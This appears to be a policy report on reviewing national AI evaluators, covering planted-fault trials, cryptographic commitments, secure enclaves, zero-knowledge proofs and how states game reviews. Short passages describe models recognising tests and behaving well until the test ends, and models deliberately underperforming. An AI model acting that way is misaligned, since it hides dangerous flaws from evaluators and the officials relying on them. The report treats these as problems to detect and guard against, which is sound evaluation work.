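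An AI programme could do the same with a developer's help. Developers often give evaluators several versions of a model before a release, and one of them could contain a planted flaw. The head of the institute would agree to receive one such model during the year without knowing when, and the testers would not know about the arrangement. Someone would have to tell them about the planted flaw before their findings reached a minister. This would be too disruptive to do often, but a single missed flaw would reveal a weakness that an announced trial might not.

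The simplest safeguard for announced trials is to limit the hours the evaluator's staff spend on them. Reviewers could compare the staff time spent on each trial model with the time spent on recent real ones. If the trial models got three times as much, the reviewers should report that next to the score.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes notice that a situation is artificial. In the Network's exercise on agents, Seah and colleagues found at least two English-language cases of this for one model and five for the other. One agent created a fake identity as the task required, but added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Some of the clues came from badly made tools, such as an imitation of GitHub's search function that did not accept the real site's commands.

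A model that realises it is being tested may behave well until the test is over, which could hide a planted flaw during a trial. The evaluator should still be held accountable for missing the flaw, because real models can do the same and a competent evaluator has to build tests realistic enough to catch them. But the preparers need to make sure that the flaw appears in ordinary use, and they should record how often. Even excellent testers may miss a flaw that appears in only 1 conversation in 10,000, so the markers should report such cases separately.

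A more serious difficulty is that the downloadable models in a trial will usually be less capable than the newest private ones, and probably worse at recognising tests, so the trial would make the evaluator look better than it is. Using the strongest downloadable models and replacing them every round would reduce this problem but not remove it. A score from two years ago should therefore count for very little, even if the institute's staff and methods have not changed.

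### Leaks of trial models

Somebody may eventually leak a trial model or its answer key. A leaked model would endanger hardly anyone if it contained harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge. The greater risk is to the validity of the scores, because an evaluator that obtained the models early could spend extra time studying them, and one that obtained the key could report the planted faults without testing for them.

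The organisers should therefore use each model in only one round and publish it afterwards. Taylor and colleagues released the models from their games, so other researchers can now practise on them. During a round, each institute should get a slightly different set of models under different code names, so that two friendly institutes cannot simply compare answers. If both make the same unusual mistakes on the models they have in common, the organisers should ask whether they shared their verdicts or merely use the same tools. If they use the same tools, the round will have revealed a weakness that affects them both, as happened with the chemists and the faulty database.

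## Proving that evaluations were run as stated, using cryptography and secure hardware

A planted-fault trial can show that an evaluator is able to find flaws, but not that it ran the tests it reported on a real model. The evaluator could have skipped half the questions, tested an older version or changed some scores afterwards. Reviewers could find out by reading everything, which the host won't allow, or by repeating the tests, which they usually can't. Cryptographers have worked on problems like this since the 1980s, and arms control researchers have used their ideas to inspect objects that the owner won't let anyone see.

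### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. The inspectors need to know that each container holds a real warhead, because the host state could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons. But any measurement good enough to identify a warhead also reveals a lot about its design. The usual answer is an "information barrier", a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. Neither side has much reason to trust the machine, since the host may worry that it stores the measurement, and the inspectors may worry that the host has rigged the light.

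*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. It gives the example of Alice, who has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and, for each pair, puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If all nine pairs match, the tenth probably does too. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. Alice could try to hide a difference between the bags by making one pair uneven, but this would work only if Bob left her that pair, a one in ten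 chance.

With warheads, detectors count neutrons instead of marbles. The inspectors also need a reference warhead that they believe is real, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. In the version that researchers later built, an inspection goes like this:

1. The two sides agree how many neutrons each detector should record when nothing stands in the beam, say 1,200.
2. The host, working alone, preloads each detector with the difference between 1,200 and the count it expects behind a real warhead. Where 500 would get through, it preloads 700.
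3. The host presents one preloaded set of detectors for each object. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The host turns on the beam, and both sides read the detectors. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200, whatever the warhead's design.

A host with a fake warhead could preload one set to suit the fake, but the trick fails if the inspectors put that set behind the real warhead. With two objects, the host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it in all five rounds.

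Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. Their detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles and had no electronics that either side could bug. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the bubble counts varied randomly around the expected number. The researchers clearly detected three altered arrangements. A fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was harder to distinguish, and they suggested repeating the test to detect differences that small. They used no nuclear material and measured the cubes from only one angle.

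A panel led by Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, found a more basic weakness. The method shows that objects match, but not that any of them is a warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that without a trustworthy reference, every object could be equivalent to an empty container and still pass. A failed match also reveals some of the preload, so even a misaligned detector could leak part of the design. But the panel liked the inspectors' last-minute choice, which would be useful with almost any instrument. AI reviewers can do the same by requiring the evaluator to finalize its evidence before they choose what to examine.

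### Commitments

A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's content now without showing it. The evaluator makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string under a good modern hash function. For a record *m*, the evaluator picks a long random number *r* and computes

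*c* = H(*r*, *m*).

The random number stops people from guessing the record from its fingerprint. Without it, if the record were just a score from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched.

Before a model arrives, the evaluator would commit to its questions, its marking scheme and its rule for what counts as dangerous. After the test, it would commit to one record for each question, containing the model version, settings, transcript and score. It can build a Merkle tree by combining the records' fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint covers them all. To open one of 200 records while keeping the other 199 hidden, the evaluator gives the reviewers that record, its random number and about eight other fingerprints. The reviewers then check that these produce the combined fingerprint.

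The reviewers draw a random sample only after the review programme has published the combined fingerprint with a date. They read the sample on site under the access rules for sensitive records. If a computer derived the sample from the fingerprint itself, the evaluator could keep changing trivial details until the sample missed the bad records. Cryptographers call this "grinding", and it could take less than a second. The reviewers should instead roll dice, or use a public source of random numbers that nobody could have predicted when the evaluator committed.

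A successful opening proves that the evaluator has not altered the record since committing to it, but not that the record was true, since a dishonest institute could invent 200 transcripts and commit to those. The developer could make this harder by separately committing to its own log of the evaluator's requests, which the reviewers could compare with the evaluator's records in their sample. Confirming the model version also requires the developer's help, because an evaluator with only a customer's access cannot fingerprint the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It has to trust that the developer served the version it named.

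Reviewers also have to trust the hash function, the date and the fairness of the draw. The method needs very little computation. In an experiment reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to every intermediate step of a language model's calculation took 5.8 milliseconds. The main burden is keeping orderly records, which a competent evaluator should do anyway.

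Governments could also commit cryptographically to information that no foreign reviewer will see for years. If the NSA committed to its classified threshold before testing a model, it could later show a court or a cleared reviewer that it had not changed the threshold to suit the developer.

### How many records to open

Suppose that an evaluator has committed to 200 records and 20 of them are defective, perhaps because the score doesn't match the transcript. Reviewers open 20 at random. The first is sound with probability 180/200. If it is, 179 of the remaining 199 are sound, and so on. The chance that the sample contains no defective record is

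(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (161/181) ≈ 0.11.

The reviewers would therefore miss every defect about 11 per cent of the time. A larger sample helps a great deal if defects are common, but much less if they are rare:

| Records opened, out of 200 | Chance of missing all of 20 defects | Chance of missing all of 4 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 81% |
| 20 | 11% | 65% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 24% |

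Opening 40 records instead of 20 is probably worth the extra time, although it shows the reviewers twice as much sensitive material. If only four records are defective, reviewers would have to open 105 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Missing them matters if they are the records that kept a model below the danger threshold. Reviewers should therefore open every record that could have changed the decision and sample only from the rest.

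### Secure enclaves

With commitments alone, somebody still has to read the opened records, and an evaluator can still invent them. A secure enclave can solve both problems for tests that run as a computer program. The enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read the data inside. Each chip uses a secret key from its maker to sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against certificates the maker publishes.

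Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how an evaluator and a developer who don't trust each other could use one:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up and sends its attestation. The evaluator and the developer each check that it is running the program they expect.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
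4. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The statement goes into a public log.

In a peer review, reviewers could take the regulator's place. They would compare the fingerprints in the signed statement with the evaluator's earlier commitments, and could confirm the score without seeing the questions or the model. Customers who later use the model inside another enclave can check that it is the version the evaluator tested, which would catch a developer that submitted one model and released another.

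Schnabl and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit the enclave, and it answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Doing without a graphics chip therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and using the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

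Some newer graphics chips can work as enclaves themselves. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for using data without seeing it, tried them in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of their real secrets. The process took 28 minutes with everybody on a call. Data transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code and approving it.

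*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial with real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's institute then tested it with its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

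*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), puts the slowdown from the enclave at under 5 per cent, citing figures from the chip's maker, NVIDIA. It also explains how two organisations can approve code that each wants to keep partly secret. Each may black out some lines, provided the software confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

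This protection was incomplete in the trial. Google had not rewritten its model to use only public functions, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code, which it knew and accepted. Google also ran the cloud and the service that checked the attestation. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user, and here the cloud company also owned the model under test. The trial is therefore good evidence that a developer will put a private model into an enclave with somebody else's secret test, but much weaker evidence that the enclave would have stopped Google from reading the questions if it had tried. For a review, it would be better to use a cloud company with no stake in the result.

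The trial also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. OpenMined warned in its earlier report that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues propose extending the method to many chips next.

### Attacks on enclaves and trust in chip makers

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for example by observing side effects of the computation or interfering with the memory. Manufacturers usually respond with an update, and because an attestation shows which version a chip is running, reviewers can reject a chip running an outdated one. Still, a host that keeps the machine in its own building for months has a good opportunity to attack it. The host and the reviewers should keep the machine where neither has sole control and erase it after each test.

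Reviewers also have to trust the company that made the chip. A manufacturer could sign a false attestation, or its government could order it to. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that faking matching results would require breaking every chip. The drawback is that each chip would handle the questions and the model, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both. It would make sense to use several makers for ordinary questions and only the most trusted one for questions about weapons.

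*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows when someone has broken into it, as the IAEA does with its equipment, rather than expect hardware that nobody can break into. This is a reasonable standard for peer review, because reviewers can repeat a test if they find signs of tampering. It doesn't help if someone steals test questions about weapons, because the theft can't be undone.

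### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics rather than secure hardware, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on public questions.

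To make a proof, the prover first commits to the model's weights. It then converts the model's calculations into whole-number arithmetic, because the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can vary with the chip and the workload. It runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about whether those values are consistent with each other. A false step anywhere would almost certainly produce a wrong answer to a challenge. The prover usually generates the challenges itself with a hash function. This is safe here because each attempt to cheat is so unlikely to succeed that retrying is hopeless, though it would be unsafe for a sample of 20 records. The verifier can check the finished proof without having the weights.

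Zero-knowledge proofs can protect a model's secrets from foreign reviewers, but on their own they don't keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer. The computer that makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so a developer that won't share its weights has to make the proof itself and will see the questions.

Proofs of a model's calculations have become much faster to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a calculation on 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as doing the calculation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's calculations for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, 41 to 50 times as long as doing the calculations. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, can prove the calculations of Llama 4 Maverick,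 the largest model in these reports, which has about 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for any one token.

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 30 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 111 | Yes |

The speeds are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and text lengths. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

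In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that zero-knowledge proofs still needed research before anyone could use them with frontier models, and found no vendor that offered them. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as the model takes to read the same text. That is far too slow for proving every reply to customers, but an evaluator might want to prove only a few hundred answers. At Solberg's prices, proving 200 answers of 4,096 tokens each, including the question, would cost about $13 and take one graphics chip around five hours. Proofs for a newer private model would probably cost more, and the published demonstrations used models with public weights.

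A more serious problem is that these proofs cover a whole-number copy of the model, which doesn't behave quite like the original. Solberg's copy chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a sample of text. FlashProve's copy differed from its original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. On a general-knowledge test, the copies of two of Solberg's three models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. Scores on a test of hacking ability may change more, so the evaluator should run its test on both versions and report any difference.

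FlashProve's usual proof also covers only one token of a reply. An optional check covers the whole reply but uses a looser standard for a match.

Some researchers reduce the work by proving only random parts of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes one such run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Song uses sampling to check the original model instead of a whole-number copy, but at his system's default settings a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Because smaller frauds take many more samples to catch, as with the 200 records, lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work by a factor of about 6.6.

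Proofs work better for tests made of fixed questions than for tests of AI agents. In a hacking exercise like AISI's, a proof could confirm what the model wrote at each step, but not that the simulated network was set up properly.

### The 2026 discoveries about 3-SAT and RSA

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard, so its refutation raises the question of whether cryptographic commitments and proofs are still safe.

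The commitments still appear to be secure. Their security depends on how hard it is to find two files with the same fingerprint, and cryptographers never derived that difficulty from the hypothesis. An attacker could rewrite the search as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have tens of thousands of variables. For illustration, suppose a new method could solve a puzzle with *n* variables in 2 to the power √*n* steps. A puzzle with 50,000 variables would then take about 2²²⁴ steps. Trying files at random finds a match for a 256-bit fingerprint in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far fewer but still impossible in practice. However, the refutation does remove one general reason to doubt that a much faster method exists.

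The other discovery concerns RSA, an old and widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reports that in November AI agents found a way around older protections for signatures and a second weakness that concerns breaking many keys in bulk. Both affect 1,024-bit keys, which security agencies have advised against for more than a decade. Hash commitments don't use RSA, and Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions. Enclaves need digital signatures, but current enclaves use longer RSA keys or other methods. The danger is more likely to come from an old server that still signs dates or software updates with a short key.

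Since AI is now producing such results every few weeks, a review programme should expect some of its methods to fail eventually. It should record which hash function each commitment uses. If cryptographers begin to doubt that function, the evaluator can commit to the same files again with a newer one, as long as it does so before anyone breaks the old one.

### What a valid proof cannot show

Suppose a review team receives a flawless proof that a model scored 12 per cent on a secret test about pathogens. The answer key may still be wrong, and the test may leave out the most dangerous pathogens. The testers may have given up too early, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which the proof would not show. Reviewers still need planted-fault trials to judge the testers' skill, and they need to read some of the questions to judge the test.

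An evaluator could also run five tests and commit only to the one with the mildest result. Reviewers can prevent this by requiring it to commit to a complete list of planned tests before the model arrives, and to account for every test on the list afterwards. Reviewers have to use the decision files to find out whether a minister read the result or whether the developer fixed the flaw, because a proof about a computation cannot show either.

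Commitments are worth requiring from the first review, because they need no special hardware and usually don't need developers' permission. Even a small institute could start making them next month. Enclaves are worth the trouble when a developer won't share its weights and an evaluator won't share its questions, as long as the test is a fixed program and the model fits in the enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs are still experimental, but they may eventually be the only option for reviewers who can't agree on which chip maker to trust.

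## How states game a review, and how it shows

A state games a review when it raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Governments usually know months in advance what reviewers will look at, and they use that time to prepare. Most gaming breaks no rules, and much of it starts as ordinary preparation, so reviewers can rarely prove that a state meant to mislead them. But they can design reviews to make gaming harder and less effective.

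### What preparation costs

The Isle of Man, a self-governing island with a large finance industry, has published an unusual amount about how it prepares for reviewers. In autumn 2026 it was due to receive a team from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that assesses countries against FATF's money-laundering standards. A bad result could put the island on FATF's grey list. Its financial regulator estimated that grey-listing might cost up to 11 per cent of GDP, or about £660 million, according to Manx Radio's *Concerns raised over anti-money laundering effectiveness as international assessment approaches*.

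*The Cost of MoneyVAL* (Morrey, 2026) lists eight approved funding bids for this work between 2022/23 and 2025/26, worth £2,952,155 in total. If the regulator's highest estimate of the cost of a grey-listing is right, the money was well spent even if it lowered the chance of one by only half a percentage point. A finance minister would therefore have reason to approve the spending even if it improved only the answers given to reviewers and not the policing itself.

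Rich states can prepare more thoroughly for a review. Chase and Reiser's *Lessons Learned from the Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, examines whether the practical difficulties of being assessed affect a country's result, and describes an evaluation as a practical exercise as well as a technical one. In RUSI's *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, Tom Keatinge called the costs "immense". Britain, he wrote, can "marshal and drill an army of civil servants", while poorer countries may struggle even to translate their documents into English. A score therefore partly reflects how much preparation a state can afford. But money does not guarantee a good score. In FATF's current round, Singapore did not get the top effectiveness rating on any outcome, while Latvia got it on five, according to RUSI's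 *Opening the Door*.

### Laws passed just before the visit

FATF's assessors visited the United Arab Emirates in July 2019. The country's laws met or largely met 34 of the 40 Recommendations, but the country showed substantial effectiveness on only 1 of the 11 outcomes. AMLC, a Dutch centre of expertise on money laundering, attributes the gap partly to important laws that had come into force just before the evaluation. FATF's *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* called improvements to the unit that analyses suspicious payments "too recent to demonstrate better operational outcomes".

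The Emirates may have been sincere in passing the laws, since a government that wants to reform will also hurry if it knows when the assessors are coming. The difference appears later, in whether officials use the new laws. FATF rates law and practice separately, so the late laws earned little credit. A return visit after a year would show whether anyone had begun to use them, but Keatinge put the usual gap between full evaluations at seven to ten years.

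There is good evidence that ratings can prompt governments to legislate. The US State Department publishes an annual report that grades other countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons found in *Politics by Number* that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and when it placed them on a watch list. However, they measured whether countries passed a law, and a country can do that without ever prosecuting a trafficker. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* adds that some graded countries hired public relations firms to improve their image.

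If, a month before a review, an AI regime acquired the power to demand models from developers, reviewers should record that the power exists but wait before crediting the regime with using it effectively. Even an unused power may work as a threat, so reviewers should also ask developers whether they have begun to hand over more.

### Rehearsed interviews and chosen firms

MONEYVAL's assessors expected to meet about 30 firms on the Isle of Man to find out how well they understood the risk of money laundering. The island's gambling regulator, the GSC, published a guide for firms that might be interviewed, *Information for private sector about the Mutual Evaluation Preparation process*. It contains sample questions from trained assessors who work for the island's government, tells firms that the national risk assessments "provide the consistent narrative", and promises briefings and debriefings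 throughout the visit.

Firms could also rehearse. Isle of Man GSC's *Information for private sector about the Mutual Evaluation process* announced mock interviews for April 2026, with a panel that included people from Georgia, Austria, Liechtenstein, Guernsey and the United States. In January, MONEYVAL's own staff held mock interviews with officials, which Isle of Man GSC's *MONEYVAL Country Training Mock Evaluation* (2026) describes as part of the standard training before an assessment.

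Some of this is useful, since a bank officer who reads the national risk assessment will probably understand the risks better. But one sample question is whether the firm knows that assessment and agrees with it. After such a briefing, a good answer mainly shows that the firm prepared for the interview. The debriefings also let people interviewed on Thursday find out what the assessors asked on Monday.

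Coached people tend to use the same phrases and to talk more fluently about policy than about actual events. Reviewers of an AI regime should therefore ask about specific cases. A tester can memorise an account of how the institute works with developers, but will find it much harder to rehearse the details of a file the reviewers picked that morning. Reviewers should also compare what testers tell them in private with emails and logs from before the government invited the review.

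The host can also influence whom the reviewers meet. The Isle of Man planned to send MONEYVAL a long list of firms. The assessors make the final choice and can add firms during the visit, but they may not think of a firm that the host left off. Joffe Trust's *Independent evidence for UK FATF MER* (2026) argues that if the assessors in Britain's coming review receive only evidence that the British government has selected, their report will reflect strengths as Britain describes them. It suggests that financial intelligence units abroad could report whether Britain has fixed the under-resourcing of its own unit, which assessors criticised in 2018. For AI, foreign institutes that have run joint tests with the evaluator could send their evidence straight to the reviewers, and so could developers.

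### Working on whatever earns points

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which the Bank dropped after a scandal over altered data, shows what governments do when they know exactly how to earn points. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used its indicators to plan reforms. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places.

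Each reform also moved a country with a committee up by about 1.03 places the following year, compared with 0.55 places for a country without one. The committees may have picked the reforms that counted most in the ranking, or they may have carried out better ones. Doshi and colleagues think the choice was strategic but do not judge the quality of the reforms. They also cite a comparison of the Bank's figures, which came from laws and official procedures, with surveys of companies. In the surveys, some companies in countries ranked poorly for construction permits got their permits faster than companies in better-ranked countries.

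An experiment in the same paper helps explain why governments cared so much. The researchers gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. They told one group that it ranked 30th and another that it ranked 130th, and gave the third no ranking. On a seven-point scale, the first group was 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing there than the second. Compared with the group that saw no ranking, the good rank raised willingness by only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance, while the bad rank lowered it by 0.98.

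If other states react to AI reviews in the same way, a government will gain more from avoiding a bad mark than from earning an excellent one. It will put its effort into whichever criterion is just below the minimum and stop once it has passed. A passing mark is still worth having if the improvement is real. But if many regimes score just above the minimum and hardly any just below it, the review programme should check whether states are doing only enough to pass or reviewers are marking too leniently.

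### Accepting the easy recommendations

A state that accepts most of its recommendations at the UN's Universal Periodic Review looks cooperative, but acceptance varies with what the recommendations ask for. In *Evolution Not Revolution*, McMahon and Johnson (2016) found that states accepted more than 90 per cent of recommendations to continue something they were already doing. States accepted 85 per cent of those asking for general action, such as to "strengthen" a policy, but only a little over half of those asking them to take a specific step or consider a change.

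The overall acceptance rate rose from 73 per cent in the first cycle of reviews to 75 per cent in the part of the second cycle studied, while acceptance of the harder recommendations fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The overall rate rose because states accepted more of the vague recommendations and because the share of recommendations to carry on as before grew from 14 to 19 per cent.

A state's friends can raise its acceptance rate without any change in its behaviour. Suppose a state accepts 53 per cent of 40 specific recommendations and 90 per cent of 60 easy ones, for an overall rate of 75 per cent. If friendly governments add another 60 easy ones, and the state again accepts 90 per cent of them, its overall rate rises to 81 per cent, although it has agreed to nothing else difficult. A low rate may only mean that a state is frank or that its reviewers were demanding. In one recent review Britain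 fully accepted 135 of 331 recommendations, or 41 per cent, partly accepted 55 and rejected 141, according to Boo, writing for Britain's equality and human rights commission.

Acceptance does predict action to some extent. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that 55 per cent of accepted recommendations had led to at least partial action two and a half years later. McMahon and Johnson put the figure at 19 per cent for recommendations that states had not accepted. Some of that gap must come from how easy the recommendations are, because states are more likely both to accept easy ones and to carry them out.

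An AI review team should grade each recommendation for difficulty before the government replies, and publish the acceptance rate for the hard ones separately. It should also write checkable recommendations, such as "obtain each covered model at least 30 days before release, starting in June." A government can get credit for "continue to strengthen cooperation with developers" without doing anything new.

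### Arguing over the draft

After MONEYVAL's visit, drafts of the report go back and forth for seven or eight months. The island's government told firms that it could use this time to clear up misunderstandings, expand on answers and "potentially make arguments" about the effectiveness ratings. Reviewers make mistakes, so a state needs a chance to correct them, but it has no reason to point out mistakes in its favour. Suppose reviewers give 16 ratings, two of them too low and two too high. The state disputes the two low ones and wins. The final report has fewer errors than the draft, but both remaining errors favour the state.

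Reviewers should recheck some undisputed ratings, starting with the highest. They should also set a cut-off date for evidence, normally the last day of the visit. Otherwise, a state could fix in March a problem that reviewers found in October, then claim that they had been wrong. The clearest warning sign is a rating that rises without new evidence from the state. A signed record of every change would make this visible.

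The final decision can also be political. Keatinge noted that in the round that began in 2014, FATF had already put members of its regional bodies on its watchlist, but did not add one of its own members until Iceland in 2019, even though several had fundamental failings. He proposed that an independent panel hear the assessors and the country and then give its own opinion.

### Real improvement or only a better score

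The Isle of Man practised its answers, but it also made real reforms after a poor assessment in 2016, though fear of the grey list may have prompted them. It strengthened its financial intelligence unit, gave investigators more resources and rewrote many of its laws. By 2022 MONEYVAL rated it compliant or largely compliant on 39 of the 40 Recommendations. But the 2016 assessors had also criticised low confiscations and weaknesses in prosecuting people who launder the proceeds of foreign crimes, and better ratings for legislation do not show whether confiscations or prosecutions improved.

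Reviewers can separate general improvement from practice on the announced tests by using a measure that the state did not prepare for. Suppose an AI evaluator knows reviewers will check whether it can repeat ten particular tests. Between two visits, its score on those ten rises from 60 to 80. On ten other tests of similar difficulty, which the reviewers pick on the day, it rises from 60 to 66. About 6 of the 20 points look like general improvement, and the other 14 look like practice. (The figures are invented, and with so few tests a real difference would need to be large before anyone relied on it.) The reviewers have to choose a new surprise set each time, because the evaluator can prepare for the old one before the next visit.

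Reviewers can also use monthly records to detect gaming. If an institute's backlog of unresolved findings shrinks only in the ten weeks before a visit and grows again afterwards, its staff were probably clearing it to impress the reviewers.

### What an AI regime could do

No AI regime has been through a peer review, so nobody has documented a state gaming one. The possibilities below are inferences from how the regimes work and from what governments have done elsewhere.

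The simplest way to game a review is to define covered models narrowly. If a state's developers release 20 powerful models in a year and the government's definition covers 5, the evaluator can report complete coverage after testing only a quarter of the models. The American definition depends on hacking ability and a classified threshold. There may be good reasons for both, and there is no evidence that officials chose them to impress foreigners, but outsiders cannot tell how many models the definition leaves out. The regime should keep a register of every model it considered, with the reason for each exclusion. Reviewers can compare the register with public release announcements, then ask what officials knew about a few of the excluded models when they made the decision. Reviewers may have to rely on employees to learn about models that a company uses only internally, which is one reason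 to give employees a confidential way to contact the review team.

An evaluator could also show reviewers only its best work. If it fixes a register of its tests with a cryptographic commitment before the visit, it can't drop the others, and reviewers can draw their own sample. Short notice makes the sample more revealing, because an institute can polish one file in a morning but not 60. Reviewers might ask at nine o'clock for three files by noon. A slow reply may have an innocent cause, such as a secure archive, but the institute should have to explain a log edited the night before.

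A national evaluator could test a different version of a model from the one the public gets, as has already happened on a public leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta had released to the public later ranked far lower. A national evaluator could make the same mistake unknowingly if a developer changed a model after the test, or could choose not to ask whether the versions match. Reviewers can buy access as ordinary customers, have the evaluator rerun a few harmless tests on the public version, and compare the scores. New safeguards can explain some differences, but the evaluator should already know about them.

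A government could classify awkward findings and publish reassuring ones. That pattern alone is weak evidence of gaming, because a finding that a model can help build a weapon is both more awkward and more dangerous to publish. Officials could remove most of the doubt by setting the secrecy level of each test before they see its results. A reviewer with security clearance should read a random sample of any decisions to raise the level afterwards. Staff who think a minister is hiding a failure also need a lawful channel to a cleared reviewer, because telling anyone else might be a crime.

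Finally, an institute could report a growing number of tests that never affect a decision. Its annual report would look impressive, and every test might be sound. If no test has ever delayed a release or led to a stronger safeguard, the models may all have been safe, or decision-makers may be ignoring the results. The decision files should show which is true, unless no result has ever come close to the government's threshold. In that case, reviewers would learn more by returning a year later, when models are more capable.

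| Method | Sign | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws passed just before the visit | Nobody has used them | Return visit after a year | Timing documented in the UAE; motive unknown |
| Coached interviews | Same phrases, few details | Private interviews about cases reviewers choose | Isle of Man |
| Host suggests whom to meet | Important firms or staff missing from the list | Reviewers' own list; evidence from outsiders | Isle of Man |
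| Effort moved to scored items | Surprise measures do not improve | New measures each round | *Doing Business* |
| Easy recommendations accepted | Specific ones refused | Difficulty graded before the reply | Universal Periodic Review |
| Ratings disputed after the draft | Ratings rise without new evidence | Cut-off date; recheck of high ratings | Isle of Man's plans; FATF |
| Covered models defined narrowly | Well-known models missing | Full register; tips from employees | Inference |
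| Only the best evaluations shown | Late or recently edited files | Reviewers' sample at short notice | Inference |
| Different version tested | Public version scores differently | Rerun on the public version | Inference for states; one developer case |
| Awkward findings classified | Secrecy level raised after the result | Cleared reviewer; whistleblower channel | Inference |
| Tests that change nothing | No decision ever follows | Decision files; return visit | Inference |

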